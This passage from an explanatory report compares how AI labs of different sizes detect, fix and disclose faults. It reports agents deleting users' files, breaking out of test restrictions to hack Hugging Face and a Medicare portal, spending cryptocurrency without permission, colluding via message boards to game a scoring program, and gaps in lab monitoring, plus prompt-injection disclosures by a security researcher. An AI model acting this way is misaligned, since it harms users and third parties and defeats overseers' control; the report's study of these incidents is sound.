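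Alphabet withdrew the feature within days despite having about 180,000 employees. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said he hoped to restore it within a couple of weeks, but Google did not begin to do so until late August, and then only for some paying users. Switching the feature off may have slowed the repair, since users could no longer encounter the fault while Google worked on a new image model. In any case, inaccurate historical pictures are a far milder harm than sexual conversations with children.

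### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, after the American government had asked it to delay the rollout. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The next day Matt Shumer, the founder of an AI start-up, reported that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), one of the model's sub-agents made the mistake during a clean-up task, and Shumer stopped it only after it had done serious damage. Within days another developer reported losing a live database. A third said he had lost files but had backups. Ticong's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (2026) reports that one of the three said the damage began after the model had finished the job.

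On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, explained the cause after the company had investigated "a handful of reports" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The variable $HOME holds the location of a user's personal folder. Sol tried to change it to point to a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the personal one. This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to their machines and turned off two protections: the sandbox, which limits what the agent can change, and an automatic review of risky commands.

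OpenAI began by changing the instructions it gives the model, steering users towards safer settings and adding safeguards, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. When OpenAI put an updated Sol into ChatGPT on 6 August, Codex users stayed on the July version (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026)). The clearest date for a fix comes from a consultancy's news summary, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). It reported on 20 August that Codex now checked the target of every deletion command, and that OpenAI had closed off a way for users to switch on full access unintentionally. The repair therefore took at most 41 days from Shumer's report. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an anonymous summary, says OpenAI also added safety training, which would take longer than editing Codex's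 code.

The delay is longer than 41 days if counted from the first warning. Two weeks before the release, OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. According to Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, the card warned that Sol tended to assume it could do anything users had not clearly forbidden, and could be careless with destructive actions. The release-day version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), says Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. It also says OpenAI had given earlier models extra prompting to stop them overwriting users' data, and had trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without such prompting. Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites. That test did not cover the $HOME mistake, so it can't show that the old prompting would have saved Shumer's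 files.

OpenAI thus released Sol knowing about the general tendency and judging it rare enough to accept. The acceptable rate depends partly on the number of users, because a lab with more users needs a lower fault rate to have the same number of accidents. If a fault occurs in one session in a million, it will appear about once every 100 days in a product with 10,000 sessions a day, and about ten times a day in a product with ten million.

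Reports of Codex deleting files go back further. A forum post from March 2026, copied on longform.social, lists cases from September, October and November 2025. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of an earlier model reported losing 700 gigabytes. While investigating complaints about GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI found that the model sometimes deleted and re-created files when an edit failed. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI promised mitigations within a week and better behaviour from future models. These faults had different causes, but the difference may not matter to a customer who has lost work. If they count as one safety issue, OpenAI had been working on it for most of a year.

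Complaints continued after the August fix. A user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* described the loss of a Mac's documents folder on 22 September, with full access switched off. The session log contained no command that would have deleted the folder, so Codex may not have been responsible. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, another user, lasertiger, blamed the later GPT-6 Sol for more than $10,000 of damage. Neither report shows that the $HOME fault came back.

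### Claude

Anthropic's models have made very similar mistakes. In December 2025, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, deleted most of the files on a user's Mac after adding the symbol for the home folder to a list of items to delete (Willison (2025)). Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case in November with the same result but a different cause. It also reports that Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, deleted at least 15,000 family photographs when its user had allowed it to remove only temporary files. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has a commercial interest in such stories.

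The closest parallel to the Sol case involved Anthropic, the smaller lab. In August 2026, Claude deleted a developer's 700-gigabyte home folder during a test of safeguards against deletion. Anthropic's safety system had automatically switched the developer to an older model, which may have contributed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. If so, a safeguard against one danger made another more likely. In September, a user alleged that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*). Without dates for Anthropic's repairs, outsiders cannot calculate how long they took.

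Anthropic has published better timelines for faults that made Claude less useful without making it dangerous. Its September 2025 postmortem described three overlapping bugs. The first, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to wrongly configured servers. It initially affected under 1 percent of requests to one model, but a routine change on 29 August made it much more common. Engineers released a fix on 4 September, which reached all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September. The company runs Claude on several kinds of chip, and the bugs were hard to recognize because they produced different symptoms on each. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Anthropic had just over a thousand employees, but its infrastructure was as complicated as a much larger company's.

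Anthropic published another postmortem in 2026, after developers had complained for months about a decline in Claude Code. O'Reilly recommended the postmortem as a model for how AI companies should communicate about quality. Both cases show how Anthropic handles faults in general, but a lab might respond faster, or more cautiously, to a fault that hurts people.

### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases using the same measures of time. Headcounts are approximate, and those for Meta and Google cover the whole parent company. Meta's times start from the Journal's April 2025 article.

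| Case | Staff at the time | Release to first public complaint | Complaint to first mitigation | Complaint to fix | Complaint to explanation | Did the fault return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o flattery (April 2025) | 3,000 | under a day | 2 days | 4 days (rollback); over 3 months (GPT-5) | 7 days for the full account | A milder form remained |
| xAI, "white genocide" posts (May 2025) | low thousands | hours | under a day | under a day | 1 to 2 days | Not in this form; another unapproved prompt change came before it |
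| xAI, antisemitic posts (July 2025) | low thousands | hours | under a day | up to 4 days | 4 days | Related answers within days |
| xAI, sexualized images (winter 2025–2026) | low thousands | days | about 2 weeks | about 3 weeks, incomplete | no detailed account | Yes, in later tests |
| Meta, chatbots and minors (2025) | 76,000 | unknown | before publication | 4 months to new training; 9 to suspension | partial, same day | Further problems reported in August |
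| Google, Gemini images (2024) | 180,000 | about 3 weeks | 1 to 2 days | about 6 months | 2 to 3 days | No prominent reports |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol deletions (2026) | 4,500 to 8,000 | 1 day | about 6 days | up to 41 days | 6 days | Similar complaints, cause unclear |
| Anthropic, Claude deletions (2025–2026) | 1,000 to 5,300 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | Similar reports over 10 months |
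| Anthropic, misdirected requests (2025; quality fault) | just over 1,000 | unknown | unknown | 30 days from the start of the bug | 43 days from the start | A separate decline in 2026 |

xAI has the shortest times in the table and Meta and Google the longest, but this is weak evidence that small labs are faster. xAI's third case took far longer than its first two, and OpenAI's two cases differ by a factor of about ten, so either company could look quick or slow depending on which case is counted.

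The comparison also covers only five companies. If size had no effect, rankings by size and by speed of correction would still match perfectly, or be perfectly reversed, by chance one time in 60. Allowing one adjacent pair to be out of order raises that to one in 12. Even a fairly tidy pattern would therefore be weak evidence. The companies don't have a settled order by size either, since Google's place depends on whether one counts all of Alphabet or only its AI division.

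Both the companies and their fixes differ. xAI's quickest fixes removed instructions from a prompt or from the code around the model. Google had to change how a model made pictures, and Meta had to change a policy as well as its models. A more dangerous fault gives a lab more reason to hurry, but also more reason to test the fix.

Finally, these cases are on record because they attracted publicity, which makes them a poor sample of all faults. Suppose two labs each have 100 faults in a year, and journalists learn only about those that last more than a week. The small lab fixes 95 within a week and the large one fixes 80. The public record then contains five faults from the small lab and 20 from the large one. The average repair time for these recorded faults could be the same at both labs, even though the large lab is slower overall. Comparing the number of recorded cases instead would not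 solve the problem, because a lab with more products and users will probably have more faults and more people to post about them.

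## What happened when warning signs appeared inside a large lab?

Most of the cases so far came to light when users or journalists noticed a fault in a released product, and outsiders can only guess what the lab's staff already knew. OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 is easier to reconstruct. It involved models under test, some employees saw the first signs, and OpenAI later published a timeline of what different groups of staff knew. The company had between 4,500 and 8,000 employees at the time.

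### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but many found ways to leave one another messages and get online, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the test. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could cheat it.

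The trouble had begun two months earlier, on 12 May, when one agent first sent a message to others during a training run, according to OpenAI's technical report. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say whether its members told anyone else.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and took it down. Responders found signs of a break-in the next day, opened a security incident and rebuilt the service. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

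Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and they attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut the agents off and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found out about its role in the Hugging Face break-in because the agents later attacked its internal systems too. A security alert went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

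### Where the time went

The table divides the period from the first message to the announcement. The date of the May sighting is approximate.

| Period | Days | Situation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | 14 | No sign that any staff had noticed the messages |
| 26 May to 27 June | 32 | One team had seen messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June to 5 July | 8 | On-call staff also knew, and let the run continue |
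| 5 to 7 July | 2 | Responders rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed |
| 7 to 19 July | 12 | Agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing |
| 19 to 20 July | 1 | Responders stopped the runs and found the connection |
| 20 to 21 July | 1 | OpenAI prepared its announcement |

At OpenAI, about 56 days passed between the first sighting and the announcement, 54 of them before the alert on 19 July. The first full security response came on 5 July, about 40 days after the sighting. OpenAI spent that time passing the finding on and triaging it.

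Responders had a rebuilt service online about five and a half hours after they opened the incident on 5 July. After the alert on 19 July, they took about as long to begin stopping runs. The first repair closed the routes that responders had found, but the agents found another within two days. If responders had known that agents had been sharing ways around restrictions for weeks, they would have had good reason to doubt that closing the routes they had found was enough.

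OpenAI responded about 54 days after the May sighting and five and a half hours after the formal alert in July. A study that measured response time from the alert would miss almost the whole delay.

Hugging Face, a far smaller company, noticed the intrusion first. It had cut the agents off by 13 July, about two days after they got into its servers, and OpenAI's alert came six days later. This is a poor test of how size matters, because the agents were inside Hugging Face's live systems, which a company has good reason to watch closely, while at OpenAI they were working in a research environment where people expected agents to behave like hackers.

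### Four explanations for the delay

The best-supported explanation is that knowledge was divided within the lab. One team had some of the information in May and on-call staff had some in June, but the leaders who needed it in July didn't have it. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI similarly says that recognizing this kind of behaviour can require specialists from its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams, and that the behaviour did not fit its usual incident categories.

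But the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July both worked on incident response, apparently in the same part of OpenAI, and only eight days separated them, so the information did not have to cross a huge company. A lab of 300 people could have the same gap between a night shift and its manager if nobody wrote a good handover note. The May sighting is better evidence that size matters, because a small lab may not have separate research and security teams, where a finding can get lost between the two. Several researchers also told METR that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, although some of the researchers may have learned this only during the investigation.

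The on-call staff may also have underestimated the danger because the alert came from ExploitGym, a test in which agents are supposed to attack software. Activity that looks like an attack is normal there, so once the staff had traced the alert to the test, they had an innocent explanation for it. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not published the staff's reasoning.

Gaps in monitoring explain a different part of the delay. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, including in many training runs and most internal programming, but they did not cover the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because it is for the version running in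 August, after OpenAI had studied the incident. Better monitoring would probably have shortened the 12 days after the restart, but the gaps don't explain the weeks in May and June, when people had already seen the behaviour and the information went no further.

Unclear authority to stop work is harder to assess. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were vague. But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, within days of the first sighting, has a section on detecting, triaging and reporting safety incidents. Responders also took a service offline on 5 July and stopped runs on 19 July, and OpenAI has disclosed no long argument over either decision. Staff evidently could stop work once they considered something a security incident. It is less clear whether the researchers in May had that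 power or knew whom to ask.

The last possibility is pressure to continue. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, two days before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. It therefore had a motive to restart quickly, but nothing it has published shows that this was why the tests restarted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says OpenAI had previously taken another misbehaving internal model offline while it built safeguards, which is some evidence against this explanation.

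Divided knowledge and the staff's underestimate of the danger together probably explain most of the 40 days before 5 July, and missing monitors explain most of the 12 days after the restart. Testing the other two explanations would require the messages staff exchanged on 27 June and between 5 and 7 July. Only divided knowledge is obviously connected to size, and it depends more on the number of specialist teams than on total headcount.

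### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI's main change is to have staff pause worrying activity before they are sure it is a problem. The company now aims for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page.

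If OpenAI had applied the rule to the alert of 19 July, responders would have paused the runs by 12:33, five hours before they actually began stopping them. That was more than two hours before agents started reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an internal system. On 27 June, the on-call staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so under the rule they could not have dismissed the alert as a false positive and would have had to pause the run, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But a pause might only have postponed the trouble, as the one in early July did, unless whoever approved the restart understood what the agents had been doing.

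The rule also stops harmless work. METR reports that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. At a hypothetical rate of one severe false alarm per 10,000 agents, each taking more than half an hour to clear up, a batch of 30,000 would cause about three unnecessary pauses. A lab running fewer agents would have fewer interruptions, but also fewer people to investigate them.

OpenAI also promised to define which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must respond and who makes each decision. It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and to all evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It paused reinforcement learning for the newest models it planned to release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. At the end of August, its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI says all this came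 at significant cost and delayed its research.

These measures need very different amounts of money and staff. Any lab can write down who may stop a run, and a small one might need only a page. Round-the-clock cover for three teams (safety, security and research) takes at least 13 people, which is over 4 percent of a lab of 300 but about 0.3 percent of a company of 4,500. A small lab could save money by letting staff sleep while on call, at the risk of a slower response.

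Large labs can also reassign staff more easily. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026. They made up about 3 percent of its workforce as of September, but would be half the staff of a 300-person lab. The cost of monitoring and paused training depends mostly on how much computing a lab does, so it doesn't clearly favour large or small labs. A small lab has less to monitor, but a company with billions in reserve can survive a long pause more easily.

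### What the outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood Research confirmed much of what the agents did, but very little about how OpenAI responded. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read or analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and its investigation and planned remedies. The investigators therefore did not assess what happened to the warning in May, why the on-call staff let the run continue or why evaluations restarted, and the only account of those decisions comes from OpenAI.

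The investigators also couldn't run the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The records were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that some judgments in drafting were affected by its wish not to discourage labs from inviting investigators in future.

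OpenAI's own report also has gaps. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that the report omits the instructions researchers gave the agents and is less technical than the one Hugging Face published a month earlier.

### Late discovery and late disclosure

Between September and mid-October 2026, the public learned of many more incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The public learned of them late partly because OpenAI didn't know about them, and partly because it knew but had not yet told anyone outside the company. Better monitoring would shorten only the first kind of delay.

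The German wiki is mainly a case of late disclosure. On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned site for German software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had treated the posts as a research finding rather than a security incident, which may be another case of staff's choice of category affecting how urgently they acted. The European Commission would not say when it had received a report from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

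OpenAI was late both to discover and to disclose an incident in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It reached public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026), though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects the published dates, puts OpenAI's discovery in mid-August and its email to the government on 10 September. By those dates, OpenAI took about 58 days to discover the access and about 26 more to tell the government, 84 days in total.

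OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident. It said it had wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The recipients were not especially quick to act either. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, which runs the portal, told the country's cyber intelligence agency four days after reading the email, and first asked OpenAI for details a week after that.

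By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, including some it had found in old records. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. Three of the four newest cases went unnoticed until August or September. In one, a model spent cryptocurrency on 26 June from a wallet it had no permission to use, and OpenAI discovered this in September. The most recent of the 19 cases happened on 6 October, so OpenAI found and published it within ten days. That delay is much shorter, but this is only one case, and OpenAI could not have published any October incidents it had not yet discovered.

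In September, OpenAI set itself targets for disclosure. Once it considers a case ready, it aims to publish within six business days, or within 12 if the case needs a minor investigation. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that complex cases, which will generally involve other organizations, go on a slower track. Any employee can report a suspected case, and those who disagree with a decision not to publish can take it to senior leaders. Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the framework is voluntary.

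The targets would probably not have applied to the Medicare intrusion, because it involved another organization and a long investigation. They also don't address late discovery. They could still help in large companies, where a series of legal, security and communications reviews can otherwise delay a report. The right to appeal lets an employee bypass a manager who doesn't think a finding is serious, which might have helped the team that saw the message board in May.

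### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July and stop all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified its testing partner and began contacting the affected organizations on 27 July, then published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

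The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that Anthropic and OpenAI both had the evidence but examined it only after an unrelated event. This fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, which began investigating on 19 July after its own security alert. OpenAI still needed Hugging Face's help to establish what its agents had done.

Anthropic's agents could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment because the outside partner that built the tests had left access on by mistake. The instructions told Claude it had no access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a supplier problem, since all of them occurred in tests from the same partner. Coordination can fail between companies as well as between departments, and a small lab that buys more of its testing from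 outside could be more exposed to failures between companies.

Anthropic had also left the same gap as OpenAI. It had strengthened its monitoring and security in the spring, but acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It generally reviewed only a sample of the records from those evaluations afterwards. Both labs employed thousands of people in July, so comparing them is of little use for judging the effect of size. The shared gap does suggest that OpenAI's problem was not unique to OpenAI.

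Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but did not find every incident. In August, staff found a fourth, from January, while gathering records for METR to examine. The company then searched about 481 million records, using a simple first pass to select 9.2 million for Claude to read, and found no other incidents as serious. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but its later assessment concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic said the first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. OpenAI had instead waited so it could give Australia a fuller account. Both choices had drawbacks, but Anthropic's seems better because an organization can start securing its systems while the lab is still working out why a model attacked them.

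The table compares these incidents. For Hugging Face, discovery means the day OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion.

| Incident | Event | Lab discovered it | Lab told those affected | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | same day |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | mid-August | 10 September | about 8 weeks | about 4 weeks |
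| Anthropic, first three | from April | 24 July | from 27 July | up to nearly 4 months | 3 days for those it reached first |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | date not published | about 7 months | unknown |

Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to discover its incidents, but it told the affected organizations much faster than OpenAI had in Australia. OpenAI notified Hugging Face the day it made the connection, when Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the cause.

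Labs that search harder for old incidents and publish what they find will look worse in a table like this than a lab that has never searched its records, which would have no delays to report. Anthropic's longest known delay in discovering an incident was under four months until staff gathered records for METR and found the January case, which raised it to about seven months. METR's investigation of Anthropic may add to the record, because the agreement runs for at least eight weeks and lets investigators look beyond the dates of the incidents.

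## Do small and large AI companies respond differently to outside reports?

OpenAI's own staff were the first to notice its agents' message board, but outside researchers report many other faults. They have to work out where to send a report, then wait for someone to read it, believe it and act on it. A big company may have a team trained to handle these reports, but each report may have to pass through more departments. At a start-up, a report may go straight to the engineer who wrote the code, or to an inbox that nobody checks.

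### Which companies accept reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that 64 percent of 264 companies building products with substantial AI capabilities gave outsiders a way to report flaws. Forty percent paid rewards for valid reports, and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned AI flaws. The researchers took the companies from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner and sorted them into three profiles.

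| Profile | Companies | Treatment of AI flaws | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | The policy covers AI flaws or gives another address for them | Google, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI |
| Silent | 115 | The company takes security reports, but its policy does not mention AI | Cursor, Samsung, Intel |
| Restrictive | 103 | The company has no channel (96) or refuses AI reports (7) | Otter, Tripadvisor, Nubank |

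Nine of the proactive companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain in detail which AI flaws they want to hear about. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, mostly add AI products or flaws to an existing list. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, exclude AI problems from their main programme and take those reports through a separate form or email address, without paying for them.

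Piao and colleagues compared companies by product, not size. They found that 8 percent of model providers lacked a channel for outside reports, against 68 percent of data science platforms. They say larger companies were more likely to run their own reward programmes, and suggest that companies without a channel may be young start-ups. But the companies' profiles don't follow size closely. Hugging Face, with a few hundred staff, is among the nine most welcoming companies, while Samsung and Intel are silent. The list of companies is public, so a researcher could add headcounts and test for a link with size. With the companies split evenly into large and small, the test would reliably detect a gap of about 17 percentage points in the share with a channel.

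In February 2024, a reviewer checked the reporting procedures of 15 companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the American or British government, and sent them test reports. The eight companies with more than 10,000 employees averaged about 12 points out of 20 and the seven smaller ones 9, but scores ranged from 5 to 20 among the large companies and from 1 to 16 among the small ones. Google scored 20, Anthropic 13, OpenAI 12 and Amazon 6. A company could earn 17 points by listing a contact address and answering messages.

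Those scores are old, and a good reporting channel does not guarantee a quick fix. Google received a report of a weakness in its Gemini models in the same month it earned full marks, and it had apparently still not fixed the weakness almost 18 months later. Amazon, which ranked near the bottom, fixed a serious flaw in 13 days in 2025.

### One researcher, many companies

Both of those reports came from Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red. In August 2025 he published a series on flaws in AI products, mostly agents that help programmers. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. Most of the flaws were of the same general kind, in which text from a stranger could make an agent act against its user. The series is the closest thing to a controlled comparison because the same person wrote all the reports, so differences in the responses are less likely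 to reflect who reported the flaw or how clearly.

Start-ups gave Rehberger some of the best and worst responses. Cursor, which makes a code editor, received a report on 30 June and had resolved the flaw a week later, according to Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, but users waited until 29 July for the release with the fix. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, acknowledged a report of 6 April within days. Four months later, it had not answered Rehberger's questions about when it would fix the flaw, according to his *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*. He published more flaws in *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, also more than 120 days after notifying the company.

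Anthropic's and OpenAI's responses differed just as much. Anthropic fixed a high-severity flaw in Claude Code in 11 days, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*. OpenAI had known since October 2024 about a flaw that could expose private data from ChatGPT. In *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger says he asked OpenAI about the flaw several times in the month before he published and got no update. He had noticed changes to the feature involved, so OpenAI may have been working on a fix.

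Among the large companies, Amazon took 13 days to fix a flaw in its programming assistant, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*. Google learned in May of a weakness in its agent Jules, but Rehberger could still demonstrate it on 15 August, when he published *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*.

The table lists eight reports from the series, in order of company size. Headcounts are approximate, and those for Google and Amazon cover the whole parent company. All dates are in 2025 unless marked.

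| Company and product | Staff | Reported | Outcome when Rehberger published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | low hundreds at most | 30 June | Resolved 7 July, released 29 July | 29 |
| Cognition, Devin (two reports) | low hundreds at most | April | No fix confirmed | over 120 |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 1,000 | 26 May | Fixed 6 June | 11 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | 3,000 | October 2024 | No fix confirmed | over 270 |
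| Google, Jules | 180,000 | 26 May | Not fixed | over 80 |
| Amazon, Q Developer (commands) | over a million | 4 July | Fixed 17 July | 13 |
| Amazon, Q Developer (hidden text) | over a million | 5 July | Resolved by 8 August | up to 34 |

The companies had fixed four of the eight flaws and had not confirmed a fix for the other four. OpenAI and Cognition had not answered Rehberger's questions about progress. Google had asked to see his drafts in advance but had not told him the status of the repair.

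At every size, one company fixed the flaws he reported and another did not. Among the start-ups, Cursor fixed them and Cognition did not; among the independent labs, Anthropic did and OpenAI did not; and among the giants, Amazon did and Google did not. Six companies are too few to show a pattern anyway. Even if size made no difference, the three companies that fixed their flaws would be the three smallest or the three largest one time in ten.

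Other posts in the series do little to change this. Sourcegraph, a small company, fixed all three flaws that Rehberger described in its programming agent, Amp, according to the posts' titles. Microsoft fixed a GitHub Copilot flaw listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025). The entry dates from August 2025, but it doesn't include the date of Rehberger's report, so it doesn't show how long the fix took.

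How much a fix would reduce a product's usefulness probably explains a company's response better than its size does. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, thought that the unfixed flaws were mostly ones that a company could close only by making its tool much less useful. Amazon's fix made its assistant ask the user before running certain commands, which is a small inconvenience. Rehberger had advised Cognition to block Devin's outgoing connections by default, but Devin is valuable because it works unsupervised with wide access to the internet. xAI faced a similar choice when Grok's popular image editing caused harm, and it responded much more slowly than when it only had to delete a bad instruction.

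Rehberger also chose which reports to publish. One stated aim of Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) was to draw attention to companies that did not respond, so unfixed flaws may be more common in the series than among all his reports. Some of the four may have been fixed soon after he published.

### The same weakness at four companies

One of the weaknesses, that text invisible to people can still influence a model, affected several companies' models, which makes for a fairer comparison. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, OpenAI was the only company Rehberger knew of that had fixed this in the model or the service that delivers it. As far as he knew, Anthropic did not intend to fix it, which left the problem to companies that build products on Claude.

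Amazon's assistant runs on Claude, so Amazon had to make its own fix. It told Rehberger on 8 August that the problem was resolved. Google accepted his report about Gemini as valid in February 2024 and passed it to the product team, but the weakness was still there in the summer of 2025. It had become more serious because newer Gemini models followed hidden instructions more often.

From smallest company to largest, Anthropic left the problem to its customers, OpenAI dealt with it, Google accepted the report without fixing the fault, and Amazon repaired its own product. Anthropic's choice would be hard to include in a table of repair times. Deciding against a fix takes no time, but every company that builds on the model, including start-ups with no security staff, then has to find and repair the same weakness. Researchers may also not know whom to tell. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies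 building on somebody else's model either forward reports or say whose model they use.

Amazon handled the engineering faster than the reporting process. Rehberger took some time to find out where to report AI flaws. He emailed an address on the product's public code page, and Amazon then asked him to resubmit through HackerOne, a platform that handles reports for many companies. Amazon's AI products were not listed there, and adding them took several more days.

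Disclosure was slow too. Amazon asked him to hold back the more serious flaw for four weeks so that it could list the flaw in the public catalogue, then decided not to list it. Its public bulletin, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), came out on 7 October, 82 days after the fix. The slow steps probably involved several departments, which roughly fits the view that the need for coordination slows large companies down. The bulletin also dates the main protection against the hidden-text flaw to 17 July, so Amazon's users may have been safer well before the 34 days had passed.

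### Reports from other researchers

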